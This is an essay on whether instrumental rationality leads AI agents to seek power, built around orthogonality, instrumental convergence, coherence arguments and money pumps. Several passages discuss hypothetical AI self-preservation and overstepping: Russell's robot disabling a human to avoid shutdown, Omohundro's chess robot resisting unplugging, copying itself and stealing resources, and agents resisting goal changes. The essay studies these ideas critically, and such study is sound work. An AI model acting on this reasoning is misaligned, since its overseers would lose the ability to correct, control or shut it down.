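# Instrumental rationality as the only standard for AI agents: does it lead to power-seeking and crowd out other values?

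## Instrumental rationality and what it means to make it the only standard

Instrumental rationality means taking effective means to one's ends, without judging the ends. In *Rationality, instrumental*, Way (2012) gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking, who would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to do nothing. Hardly any philosophers deny that this is part of acting rationally, and some hold that it is the whole of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) points out that the view that it is the whole of rationality appears to threaten the authority of morality, because acting morally may sometimes be a poor means to a person's ends.

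The view now matters in practice because people build agents that roughly fit it. An AI agent receives a goal from a person, usually with some constraints, and works out the steps itself. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi, which would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every action. Since well before today's language models, some researchers have worried that a capable enough agent of this kind would seek power, resources and its own survival whatever its goal, and that these aims would override anything else it valued. Others think the worry rests on a mistake. The dispute is hard to settle partly because its key words each have several meanings, and an argument that works for one meaning often fails for another.

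### Coffee and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. Its objective covers only one feature of the room, which in effect makes it indifferent to the rest, so it would break something for even a tiny gain on the task. A designer can subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and many other things that nobody thought to list.

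For the coffee robot, delivering the coffee is a *final goal*, something it values for its own sake. Reaching the kitchen and staying in working order are *instrumental goals*, which it pursues because they help with another goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that a coffee robot doesn't need to fear death to get out of a truck's way. It only needs to recognize that it can't deliver the coffee if it is crushed. If sacrificing itself were the best way to deliver the coffee, the same robot might do so more readily than a human would.

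How much the robot cares about the vase takes numbers to express. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number that represents how much the agent prefers it. Most acts have uncertain results, so the agent weights each outcome's utility by the probability of that outcome and adds up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes the expected utility of an act *A* as

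EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and P_A(o) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *A*. An *expected utility maximiser* picks the option for which this total is highest.

Suppose, using invented figures, that delivered coffee is worth 100, no coffee is worth 0, and a broken vase subtracts an amount *w*. Going straight down the corridor delivers the coffee with probability 0.99 and certainly breaks the vase. A detour spares the vase but takes longer, which lowers the probability of delivery to 0.95. The expected value of going straight is then 99 − *w*, and that of the detour is 95.

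| Cost of a broken vase (*w*) | Straight | Detour | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (does not care) | 99 | 95 | breaks the vase |
| 1 (cares a little) | 98 | 95 | breaks the vase |
| 10 (cares more) | 89 | 95 | takes the detour |

The robot that cares a little about the vase behaves the same way as the robot that does not care at all. The robots with *w* = 1 and *w* = 10 also rank the four outcomes in the same order: coffee and an intact vase, coffee and a broken vase, no coffee and an intact vase, no coffee and a broken vase. They act differently because the gaps between the outcomes differ in size. Knowing what an agent values, and in what order, is therefore not enough to predict what it will sacrifice.

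Tarsney (2025) stresses in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, so the utilities can be as selfless as one likes. He treats maximisation as a substantive assumption about what instrumental rationality is, though it is standard in the technical literature on AI safety.

### Orthogonality and convergence

Most of the debate centres on two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom paired in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a highly intelligent agent could in principle devote itself to counting the grains of sand on one island. He allows for exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid,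 which might not stay intelligent for long.

The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Later writers group most of these proposed goals under *power*, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whichever of them the agent turns out to want. For Bostrom, the thesis means that even if an agent's intelligence doesn't reveal its final goals, an observer can still predict some of what it will try to get.

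Critics have challenged both theses. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that orthogonality assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, making the paperclip-factory scenarios built on it highly unrealistic. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a gap in the convergence thesis. Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things would help with many goals to the claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe also needs a third claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people who want some money have no wish to rule the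 world, so evidence that power is useful does not by itself establish this claim.

### Three meanings of "absolute"

People who say that an agent makes instrumental rationality absolute may have any of three things in mind.

The *sole standard* is the view that an agent should be evaluated only by how well it achieves its given ends. By this standard, the robot that gives no weight to the vase and the robot that takes the detour both do perfectly well, since each picks the best means to its ends.

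*Unlimited pursuit* means pursuing a goal with no stopping point and no forbidden means. Even a modest goal may not rule it out. In Bostrom's example, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them, then use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check raises the probability of success by less than the one before, but a maximiser with no better option has no reason to stop. Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Facebook, argued in an online exchange reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that once a robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has a motive for self-preservation and its owner can switch it off. But a robot that assigned utility to the coffee's *having arrived* could keep inspecting the cup for the same reason that the paperclip agent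 keeps checking. LeCun's argument therefore depends on how the goal is written and on whether further checking reduces the agent's utility, and a phrase like "fetch the coffee" specifies neither.

The penalty *w* discourages breaking the vase but does not forbid it. If the coffee became worth 1,000 instead of 100, going straight would be worth 980 even to the robot with *w* = 10, against 950 for the detour, so it would break the vase. A *side constraint* is a limit on what an agent may do that is not traded against its goals. A robot with a side constraint against breaking vases would take the detour however much the coffee was worth. Amodei and colleagues had something close to this in mind when they suggested that designers who write "perform task X" usually mean "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

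*Capability as a final goal* means valuing power, resources or intelligence for their own sake. People can mistakenly infer such a goal from behaviour. *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of aeroplane passengers, who all have tickets, though it would be silly to conclude that they have an independent drive to buy them. But engineers can build agents that do have such a goal, for example by rewarding *empowerment*. This measure from information theory is the largest amount of information that an agent's possible actions can carry about its future state. An agent locked in a small room has more empowerment if it has the key. Amodei and colleagues note that researchers often use empowerment as a reward in itself, and that agents with no other reward then do things like picking up keys. Empowerment is an imperfect measure of power, since a button that cuts the electricity to a million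 houses counts for only one bit. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) proposes an internal target instead, the agent's capacity to control and expand its own model of the world, which comes close to making intelligence the goal.

This outcome can also arise without anyone intending it. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argues that an AI that wants power for itself and one that wants it temporarily, to finish its user's task, take the same actions during training, so rewarding those actions might strengthen either motive. The philosopher Nick Land, as interpreted in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, goes further and denies that drives such as self-preservation were ever merely tools for arbitrary ends.

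The coffee robot can have each of these features without the others. If its makers judge it only by the instrumental standard, and give it *w* = 10 and a goal that ends when the cup reaches the desk, it takes the detour, hands over the coffee and stops. It doesn't pursue its goal without limit or value power for its own sake. A second robot, also with *w* = 10, charges down the corridor because it pursues coffee by every means available. This robot *fails* the instrumental standard, since by its own utilities it chose an option worth 89 when one worth 95 was available. A third robot values holding keys to rooms it will never enter, but only at a fraction of a point per key, and it never breaks anything to get one and shuts down at six. It has capability as a final goal in a mild and possibly harmless form, and its makers may judge it by how it behaves as much as by its results.

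### How other values lose out

*Displacement* occurs when an agent still holds a value but acts against it because another goal outweighs it. The robot with *w* = 1 is an example. It does care about the vase, since it would go round it if the longer route were reliable enough. With a success probability of 0.985, the longer route would be worth 98.5, compared with 98 for the shorter one, and the robot would take it.

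*Value change* occurs when an agent stops holding a value or acquires a new final goal. Suppose engineers retrain the careful robot on delivery times alone and *w* drifts from 10 to 0. Improving the detour will no longer get the robot to take it if it remains even slightly worse for the coffee, because the robot has lost the value that favored the detour. An agent may have its own reasons to resist such a change. Protecting its present final goals from change is called *goal preservation*, and when it succeeds, it protects bad values as well as good ones.

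In *selection*, agents with a value become rarer because agents without it grow or spread faster, even if no agent changes internally. Suppose there are equal numbers of careful and careless robots, and the careless line doubles every year because offices prefer faster coffee, while the careful line grows by half. After ten years there are almost 58 times as many careful robots as at the start, all as careful as ever, but they make up only about one robot in nineteen. An engineer who examined the robots one at a time would find nothing wrong with the careful robots' values and would miss the change in the population.

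### Three strengths of "necessarily"

The strongest reading of "necessarily" covers every possible agent, so a single coherent counterexample would refute it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the word in his exchange with LeCun when describing a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the robot will "necessarily" press the button, without hatred or a survival instinct, because pressing it is part of the optimal solution. The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that attacking humans would invite retaliation. Russell answered that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Russell is right about his model, but the result depends on a reward that includes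 only coffee and a button that carries no penalty for pressing it. If the reward also included the human's safety, the result would depend on how much weight that safety received, as in the vase example.

A weaker reading covers most possible goals, which requires a way to count goals. Tarsney imagines an agent whose utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other and rules out no assignment of utilities. Roughly, a convergent instrumental goal is one that a rational agent with such random goals would be more likely than not to pursue. This makes the claim precise enough to prove or disprove. But it also makes the claim about agents somewhat unlike a robot anyone would use in an office, because a robot with random goals is as likely to prefer the vase broken as whole.

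Or the claim may be about what is likely for the systems that people actually train, whose goals come from developers, data and rewards. LeCun's main reply to Russell concerns this version of the claim. He thought one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Russell answered that people do this sort of thing all the time, and pointed to social media systems that maximised clicks. Training can also produce goals that no developer chose, such as *reward-seeking*, a trained model's tendency to aim at whatever its grader will score highly. Joe Carlsmith writes in his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that to predict what a particular system will do, one has to weigh all of its motives and options together, rather than just find *some* incentive to seek power. These include its aversion to the steps it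 would have to take and how content it would be to carry on as normal.

Writers on both sides shift between these readings. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a theoretical possibility and then use it as evidence that hostile AI is likely. Bostrom presented the thesis as a claim about logical possibility, and added that it does not mean a superintelligent agent could easily be given any goal in practice. The answer may differ at each strength of the claim, and does not always get weaker from one to the next. A claim that fails for some possible agent may hold for most possible goals, then fail again for trained systems if developers select an unusual subset of those goals. A goal that is extremely rare among all possible goals could also be common in practice if training rewards it.

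## What instrumental rationality demands and what it leaves open

The best-known defence of the sole standard comes from David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that we use reason to learn what is true and what causes what, but that this knowledge alone moves nobody to act. A person who learns that a bridge is about to collapse stays off it only because she doesn't want to fall. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", meaning desires and aversions of every kind. He allowed that people can loosely call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or when someone chooses means that won't satisfy it, but he thought the mistake in both cases was in the belief. When the beliefs are correct, he held, no preference is contrary to reason, even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratch on his finger.

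Hume didn't recommend this preference. He thought morality came from feeling, above all from sympathy with other people. On his view, reason supports neither the coffee robot's concern for the vase nor its wish to deliver coffee. This theory of motivation can support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, though Bostrom denied that the thesis depends on it.

### Whether the standard can stand alone

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (first published in 1997), Korsgaard (2008) asks why reason requires people even to take the means to their ends. Part of her case against Hume is that his theory can't explain how this requirement guides anyone.

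If a person's end is whatever she wants most at the time, a smoker who has decided to quit makes no mistake when she buys a packet of cigarettes on the way home. At the till she wants the cigarettes more than she wants to quit, so smoking is her end and buying the packet is a good means to it. By the same reasoning, people fail to take the means to their ends only through ignorance, so the principle "take the means to your ends" describes whatever they do and gives them no guidance.

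We can fault the smoker only if we assume she is still committed to an end while she is tempted to act against it. Korsgaard thinks such a commitment needs support from reasons for having the end. She concludes in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone, because nothing requires people to take the means to any end unless some principles direct them to adopt certain ends.

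A Humean can accept the first half of this argument and reject the second. The smoker made a plan yesterday and still has it, as her annoyance with herself this evening will show, but she acted against it. That conflict exists whether or not the plan was good. Likewise, a burglar who forgets his crowbar has botched the burglary, and people can point this out without implying that he had any reason to burgle. This reply seems right about what counts as a mistake. It is less successful at explaining why the burglar *ought* to have brought the crowbar, and many Humeans would deny that he ought to have.

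Korsgaard's argument matters less for AI than for ethics. She asks what gives a principle authority over someone who can ask why she should follow it. If Korsgaard is right, perhaps no rational requirement applies to a route planner at all, but it still finds the shortest road without regarding the destination as worth reaching. Her argument therefore gives people a reason not to *judge* agents by instrumental rationality alone, but engineers can still build agents that behave as if no other standard existed.

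### Take the means or give up the end

The burglar also shows why the principle needs careful wording. Philosophers distinguish two versions, which differ in how much the word "requires" covers:

- **Narrow scope:** if you intend an end and believe that some step is necessary for it, then rationality requires you to intend the step.
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe that some step is necessary for it, you intend the step.

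On the narrow version, a man who intends to poison his neighbour is rationally required to buy poison. The wide version, which philosophers often call *means-end coherence*, avoids this result. It only rules out intending the end and believing the step necessary while not intending the step. The poisoner can comply by buying poison, by giving up his plan, or, if the evidence allows, by changing his mind about whether the step is necessary.

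Some philosophers object that these two ways of restoring coherence are not equally good. Someone who stops intending to quit smoking because she has just seen a cigarette seems to be rationalising. Perhaps she is, but then the case against her must rest on other grounds, such as her health or her earlier judgement about what mattered, because means-end coherence by itself doesn't favour either option.

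Suppose the robot in Russell's toy model intends to deliver coffee and believes it can't do so without pressing the button that switches off the human. It is coherent whether it presses the button or gives up on delivering the coffee. An observer who knows only that the robot is instrumentally rational can't predict which it will do, because, as with the vase, that depends on how much it values coffee compared with everything else.

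Expected utility theory supplies those comparisons, but it doesn't require them to favour any option. If an agent assigns a utility of 5 to every possible outcome, seizing a data centre and sitting still both have an expected utility of 5, and anything the agent does is rational. It has no reason to seek power, because power helps only an agent that prefers some outcomes to others. Tarsney excludes indifferent agents from his analysis for this reason. So the instrumental standard gives an agent no reason to choose one action over another unless the agent has preferences, which must come from another source.

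### Weber and Horkheimer

Social theorists worried about reason confined to means long before anyone applied the idea to machines. The sociologist Max Weber's *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, contrasts two kinds of rational action. In *instrumentally rational* action, a person weighs ends, means and side effects against one another. In *value-rational* action, she does something because she believes the act itself is right, whatever the consequences. A captain acts this second way if he stays aboard a sinking ship out of duty, though he can save nobody by staying. Weber observed that value-rational action always looks irrational from the instrumental point of view, and more so the more absolute the value is. The captain treats his duty as something like a side constraint, whereas an instrumental reasoner would weigh breaking it against other considerations.

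Max Horkheimer, a leading member of the Frankfurt School of critical theorists, used a similar contrast in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) to explain what he thought was wrong with modern societies. Earlier philosophers had expected reason to establish which ends were worth having. He thought modern societies had reduced it to choosing means, and reason of that kind cannot criticise an end. Skill in logistics, for example, can serve a hospital or an occupying army, and it gives no grounds for objecting to either.

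If Horkheimer is right, reason no longer supports values such as justice and tolerance, but people may still hold them. Horkheimer himself wrote that they were still aims, although they no longer had any rational authority to support them. Parents look after their children without waiting for proof that they should, and Hume, who accepted nearly the same account of reason, expected moral feeling to survive it. The claim that people will lose these values is a further claim about causes, which philosophy alone can't establish. For example, fairness might be displaced when an official who can't put a number on it gives way to a colleague who can put one on cost, or selected against when firms promote managers who ignore it.

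The diagnosis does identify a weakness, though. If engineers retrain the careful robot until it no longer cares about vases, its means-ends reasoning will give it no reason to consider the change an error. A robot that could give reasons for its concern might at least notice that it once had an argument for caring about vases and has not refuted it.

Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, uses Weber's distinction between instrumental and value rationality to argue that AI has only the first, which makes it a tool that people could misuse disastrously. Xie gives little support for the claim that AI lacks value rationality, mostly listing things that humans can do and AI supposedly can't. Xie also describes AI as only executing predefined programs, which describes current agents poorly. Judged only by its behaviour, a machine that refused certain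 acts whatever the results would count as value-rational, and nothing about machines as such rules that out.

### Russell's "standard model"

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell calls AI researchers' usual approach the "standard model". They build a machine that optimises, give it an objective, and judge it by how well it achieves that objective. The objective is winning for a chess program, minimising travel time for a route planner, and maximising reward for a reinforcement learner. This approach makes instrumental rationality the only standard in engineering practice. Wright and Sparks call it an extreme form of instrumentalism in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (2023).

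The practice also changes what means-end coherence requires. A person who finds that her end requires something terrible can stay coherent by giving up the end, but a machine with a fixed objective can do so only by taking the means, unless the objective itself gives enough weight to whatever the means would damage. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, note that the formal theory also treats the objective as fixed. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, optimises whatever reward function its designers choose and cannot revise it.

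Russell thinks the standard model is a mistake because people are bad at stating what they want precisely enough for a machine that optimises exactly the objective it is given. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He proposes machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine has an incentive to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off.

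Wright and Sparks welcome this as a retreat from pure instrumentalism but think Russell should have gone further, because people sometimes want bad things. They want machines that reason about which ends are good. They also hold that a machine which doesn't do what there is good reason to do isn't really intelligent, however skilfully it satisfies people's preferences. This second claim is mostly about the word "intelligent", and a machine that found brilliant means to pointless ends would be just as dangerous if we called it unintelligent. The proposal to build machines that judge ends is more substantial, and riskier, since such a machine may judge wrongly or reject the ends of the people it works for. Russell's machine avoids some of this risk by deferring to people, but it is still an instrumental reasoner, because its final goal is to satisfy human preferences and it treats learning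 about them as a means to that goal.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon use this disagreement about what intelligence includes to attack the usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI. As they state it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. They think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means *general* intelligence, the human kind and more of it, which includes reflecting on one's goals. In the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. On their reading, the argument is invalid because the word changes meaning between the premises.

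Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout. If it means general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful, because people do reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise looks doubtful instead. Go programs play far better than any human but are harmless because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to step outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who solves the problem he is given, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A program that can widen its view like the general seems to have general intelligence. They ask why such a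 program could realise all this but not that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from coming to accept it. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. If "utility" means utility by the program's own goal, the answer is no, because killing everyone has zero utility when the number of wins is held equal. If it means something else, such as the balance of pleasure over suffering, the program can agree that killing everyone would be bad by that measure without changing what it does. And if it considers whether a different goal would be better, it needs a test of "better", and the one it has is its present goal.

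The example of the general supports Häggström's view. The general gives up the battle to win the war, so she is revising an instrumental goal in the service of another goal that she never questions. She can step back to see more of the situation without stepping back from everything she wants.

Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if three things were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it. But he admits that his reply is partly circular, because he assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of any kind, which would be false if the Tall Order held. Even if it does hold, people might not be safe. Häggström cites Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that discovers that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and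 converts matter into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram, a measure on which human brains would do badly. Müller and Cannon likewise allow that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction was ethically best.

Stuart Armstrong suggested an intermediate possibility to Häggström. Agents that reflect on their goals might settle on one of a limited number of final goals, fewer than the orthogonality thesis implies but more than one. Designers would then need to work out which starting goals lead to which final goals.

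Häggström's reply is convincing for a Go program with one sharply defined goal, but less so for other kinds of agents. He suggests that humans revise their goals because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. An AI system with several vague and competing aims might revise them for the same reason, without being guided by moral truth. So it matters whether becoming more rational would give such a system a single, definite utility function.

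### Money pumps

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the maximising of expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
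- **Independence:** an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to having B for certain, provided the chance of C is small enough. It also prefers B to such a gamble if the chance of C is large enough.

This result doesn't establish whether any real agent meets the conditions. *Coherence arguments* are meant to address this by showing that an agent that violates the conditions will harm itself by its own standards. They usually rely on a *money pump*, a series of trades that the agent willingly accepts and that is certain to leave it worse off.

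Suppose an office assistant has €100 and a booking for room A. It would pay €1 to swap A for B, €1 to swap B for C, and €1 to swap C for A. After these three swaps it has room A again and €97, and after 33 such rounds it has room A and €1. Users would soon replace an assistant like this, so it is reasonable to expect capable agents to avoid such obvious cycles.

Completeness is harder to defend, because an agent can lack a preference in two ways. Suppose an assistant that acquires works for a museum has no preference between a painting and a manuscript. If it is indifferent, it will prefer the painting plus €1 to the manuscript. But it may still have no preference after the euro is added, because the two works are too different to compare so finely. In that case it has a *preferential gap*, and its preferences are incomplete.

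No utility function can represent a gap of this kind. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who has no preference between mushroom and anchovy pizza, or between anchovy and pepperoni, but prefers pepperoni to mushroom. If having no preference meant equal utility, all three pizzas would have the same utility, and this person could not prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

The money pump against the museum's assistant runs as follows.

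| Step | Offer | If it accepts, it has |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | painting and €100 |
| 1 | swap the painting for the manuscript | manuscript and €100 |
| 2 | swap the manuscript for the painting, for a €1 fee | painting and €99 |

The assistant has no objection to the first swap, and none to the second because a difference of €1 doesn't settle the comparison. Yet it ends up with the painting and €99 when it could have kept the painting and €100. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the most extensive version of this argument comes from Gustafsson (2022), who uses a money pump to argue for completeness and then relies on completeness to argue for the other three conditions. If the money pump argument fails, his arguments for the other three lose a premise.

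The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that the assistant can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. At step 2 it has turned down the painting and €100, which it prefers to the painting and €99. It therefore keeps the manuscript and, judged by its own preferences, loses nothing.

The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the preferences are transitive, the agent looks ahead, and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z, which is worse than Y. The rule forbids Y, but it also forbids Z, because Z is worse than X too. Since everything the agent could reach by turning down X was worse than X, an agent that looked ahead would have taken X. An unexpected offer might still leave the agent worse off, but the cause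 would be its ignorance of what was coming, which a complete ranking would not fix.

Petersen (2023) develops the idea formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent that follows his rule compares whole plans and picks among those acceptable at the time of choosing. The rule is meant to keep the agent from ever accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain.

These rules make an agent's choices depend on its past. Two assistants may hold the same manuscript and €100 and receive the same offer, yet one may accept while the other must refuse, because of what each turned down earlier. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, since only the options still ahead should matter. For predicting AI, though, it is enough that an agent *could* work this way, and one with a record of its earlier steps easily could. A more serious worry is that the rule gradually fills the gaps in the agent's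 preferences. After step 1, the assistant behaves as if it preferred the manuscript to the painting and €99. Over a long series of choices, it might come to look much like an agent with a complete ranking.

Gaps in an agent's preferences matter for safety partly because some researchers hope to use them to keep the agent neutral about when people shut it down. Current training data may hide the gaps in people's own preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who compare answers for AI developers generally have to pick one and can't reply that the two are incomparable. The data then records a preference where the person has a gap.

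### What avoiding exploitation is worth

Adam Bales, another philosopher, questions whether capable agents would bother to become immune to money pumps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* summarises his argument that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have significant drawbacks and brings limited benefits. Vulnerability to money pumps harms an agent only if someone finds it and has the means to exploit it, and a swindler can usually do better by lying to the agent about the goods. Keeping all its preferences consistent also takes computation that the agent could use for the task.

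Bales uses company boards as an example. Suppose three directors rank three plans like this:

| Director | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Carol | Z | X | Y |

Each director's ranking is consistent, but by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, the same kind of cycle that cost the office assistant €99. Yet boards that decide by majority vote run successful companies under heavy competition. Bales concludes that pressure to be capable will probably push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, mostly in situations where exploitation is a real danger, without taking them all the way.

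He also points out that nobody had found a money pump against agents that violate continuity. This matters because continuity is the condition that makes every value tradable against others. Suppose delivering coffee is worth 100 to the robot, breaking a vase subtracts *w*, and the robot has a probability *q* of breaking the vase on the way. Staying put is worth 0, and delivering is worth 100 − *wq*. With *w* = 1,000, the robot delivers whenever *q* is below one in ten. With *w* = 1,000,000, it delivers whenever *q* is below one in ten thousand. However large *w* is, the robot will accept a small enough risk. A robot that refuses any risk to the vase, however small, for any amount of coffee violates continuity.

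Such a robot would pay a cent to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, and just as much to remove a risk a billion times smaller. It might never leave its charging dock. These are problems, but no known series of trades guarantees it a loss, so the money-pump argument gives no reason to think that a rational agent must be willing to gamble with everything it values.

### Any behaviour maximises something

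Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that an observer can infer almost nothing about what an AI system will do from the fact that it meets all four conditions. Any behaviour maximises expected utility if the utility function assigns 1 to every history of the world in which the agent behaves in exactly that way, and 0 to every other history. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. With the right utility function, twitching is optimal, and seizing a power station would interrupt it. Even the office assistant that paid €99 to end up in the same room can count as a maximiser, if it valued going round in circles.

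The trick works because the utilities apply to whole histories, including each of the agent's movements. If they applied only to *states*, snapshots of the world at a given time, circling back to the same room with less money would be harder to justify. But as Shah notes, an AI system's preferences need not concern only states, and people's preferences often don't. Someone may care about how she won a race as well as whether she won. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts his conclusion that coherence doesn't logically require an agent to pursue goals in any ordinary sense.

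Others accept the logic but doubt that it matters much in practice. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection, which is that the systems worth modelling as maximisers will tend to look goal-directed. Modelling the twitching robot this way is useless because its utility function is just a list of its twitches. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argues that coherence pushes agents towards consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely, even if it doesn't entail that they will.

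Both replies are plausible for agents that already care how the world turns out. Training can give agents that concern, though coherence can't. A developer who scores a coding agent only on whether the finished program runs rewards it for bringing about an outcome and penalizes it for acting without making progress. Developers train many agents in roughly this way, so there is good reason to expect goal-directed ones. Such scoring also doesn't penalize an agent for deleting a file or stealing a password unless the developer thought to check for that.

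## The argument from any goal to power, resources and survival

An agent that cares how the world turns out has some reason to care about anything that affects its ability to change the world. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro built on this observation in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

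His example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. In a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that unless people designed this robot very carefully, it would stop them from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He assumed only that the robot would take the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether it ran on neural networks or theorem provers.

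Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals is nearly the same: survival, goal preservation, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. If the argument works, each goal on the list follows from an agent's final goal and facts about its situation, so the goal may not follow if those facts differ.

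### Survival

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued that the chess robot has a reason to survive because it can't play good chess once someone turns it off. The coffee robot has the same kind of reason to avoid the truck.

The inference is fine, but it depends on exactly what the robot wants. If it wants good chess to be played, no matter by whom, turning it off may barely hinder that goal. In Bostrom's more careful version of the premise, the goal must extend into the future and the agent's continued presence must make success more likely. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a more extreme case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself to make way for the stronger one.

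Omohundro (2013) replied in *Rational agents have universal drives* that each copy would still usually want to survive, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. This gives each copy some reason to protect itself, though a weaker one than the original robot had, and that reason gets weaker as the copies get better at checking one another.

### Goal preservation

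Omohundro expects the chess robot to resist being reprogrammed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess, which is bad by its present utility function. Bostrom's more general reason is that an agent is more likely to work for its present final goals in the future if it still has them. This applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent changes its instrumental goals whenever it learns something relevant. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires goal preservation.

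People who accept the argument still allow exceptions, mostly because of how others will react. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might start to value revenge for its own sake to make its threats believable. Omohundro imagines defeated military systems that accept changes to their goals to avoid destruction, if they can keep some of the original ones. In all these cases the agent gives up part of its goal system for the benefit of the rest, so the same reasoning applies. A more thorough exception is an agent with a final goal about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate.

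### Self-improvement

An agent that makes its algorithms more efficient does the work once and benefits for as long as it runs. Omohundro therefore thought it was hopeless to try to prevent self-improvement. If people denied a system access to its own code, it might build a second machine to run the improved version. He also expected the system to modify itself carefully, because a change that subtly altered its goals would do damage for as long as it ran.

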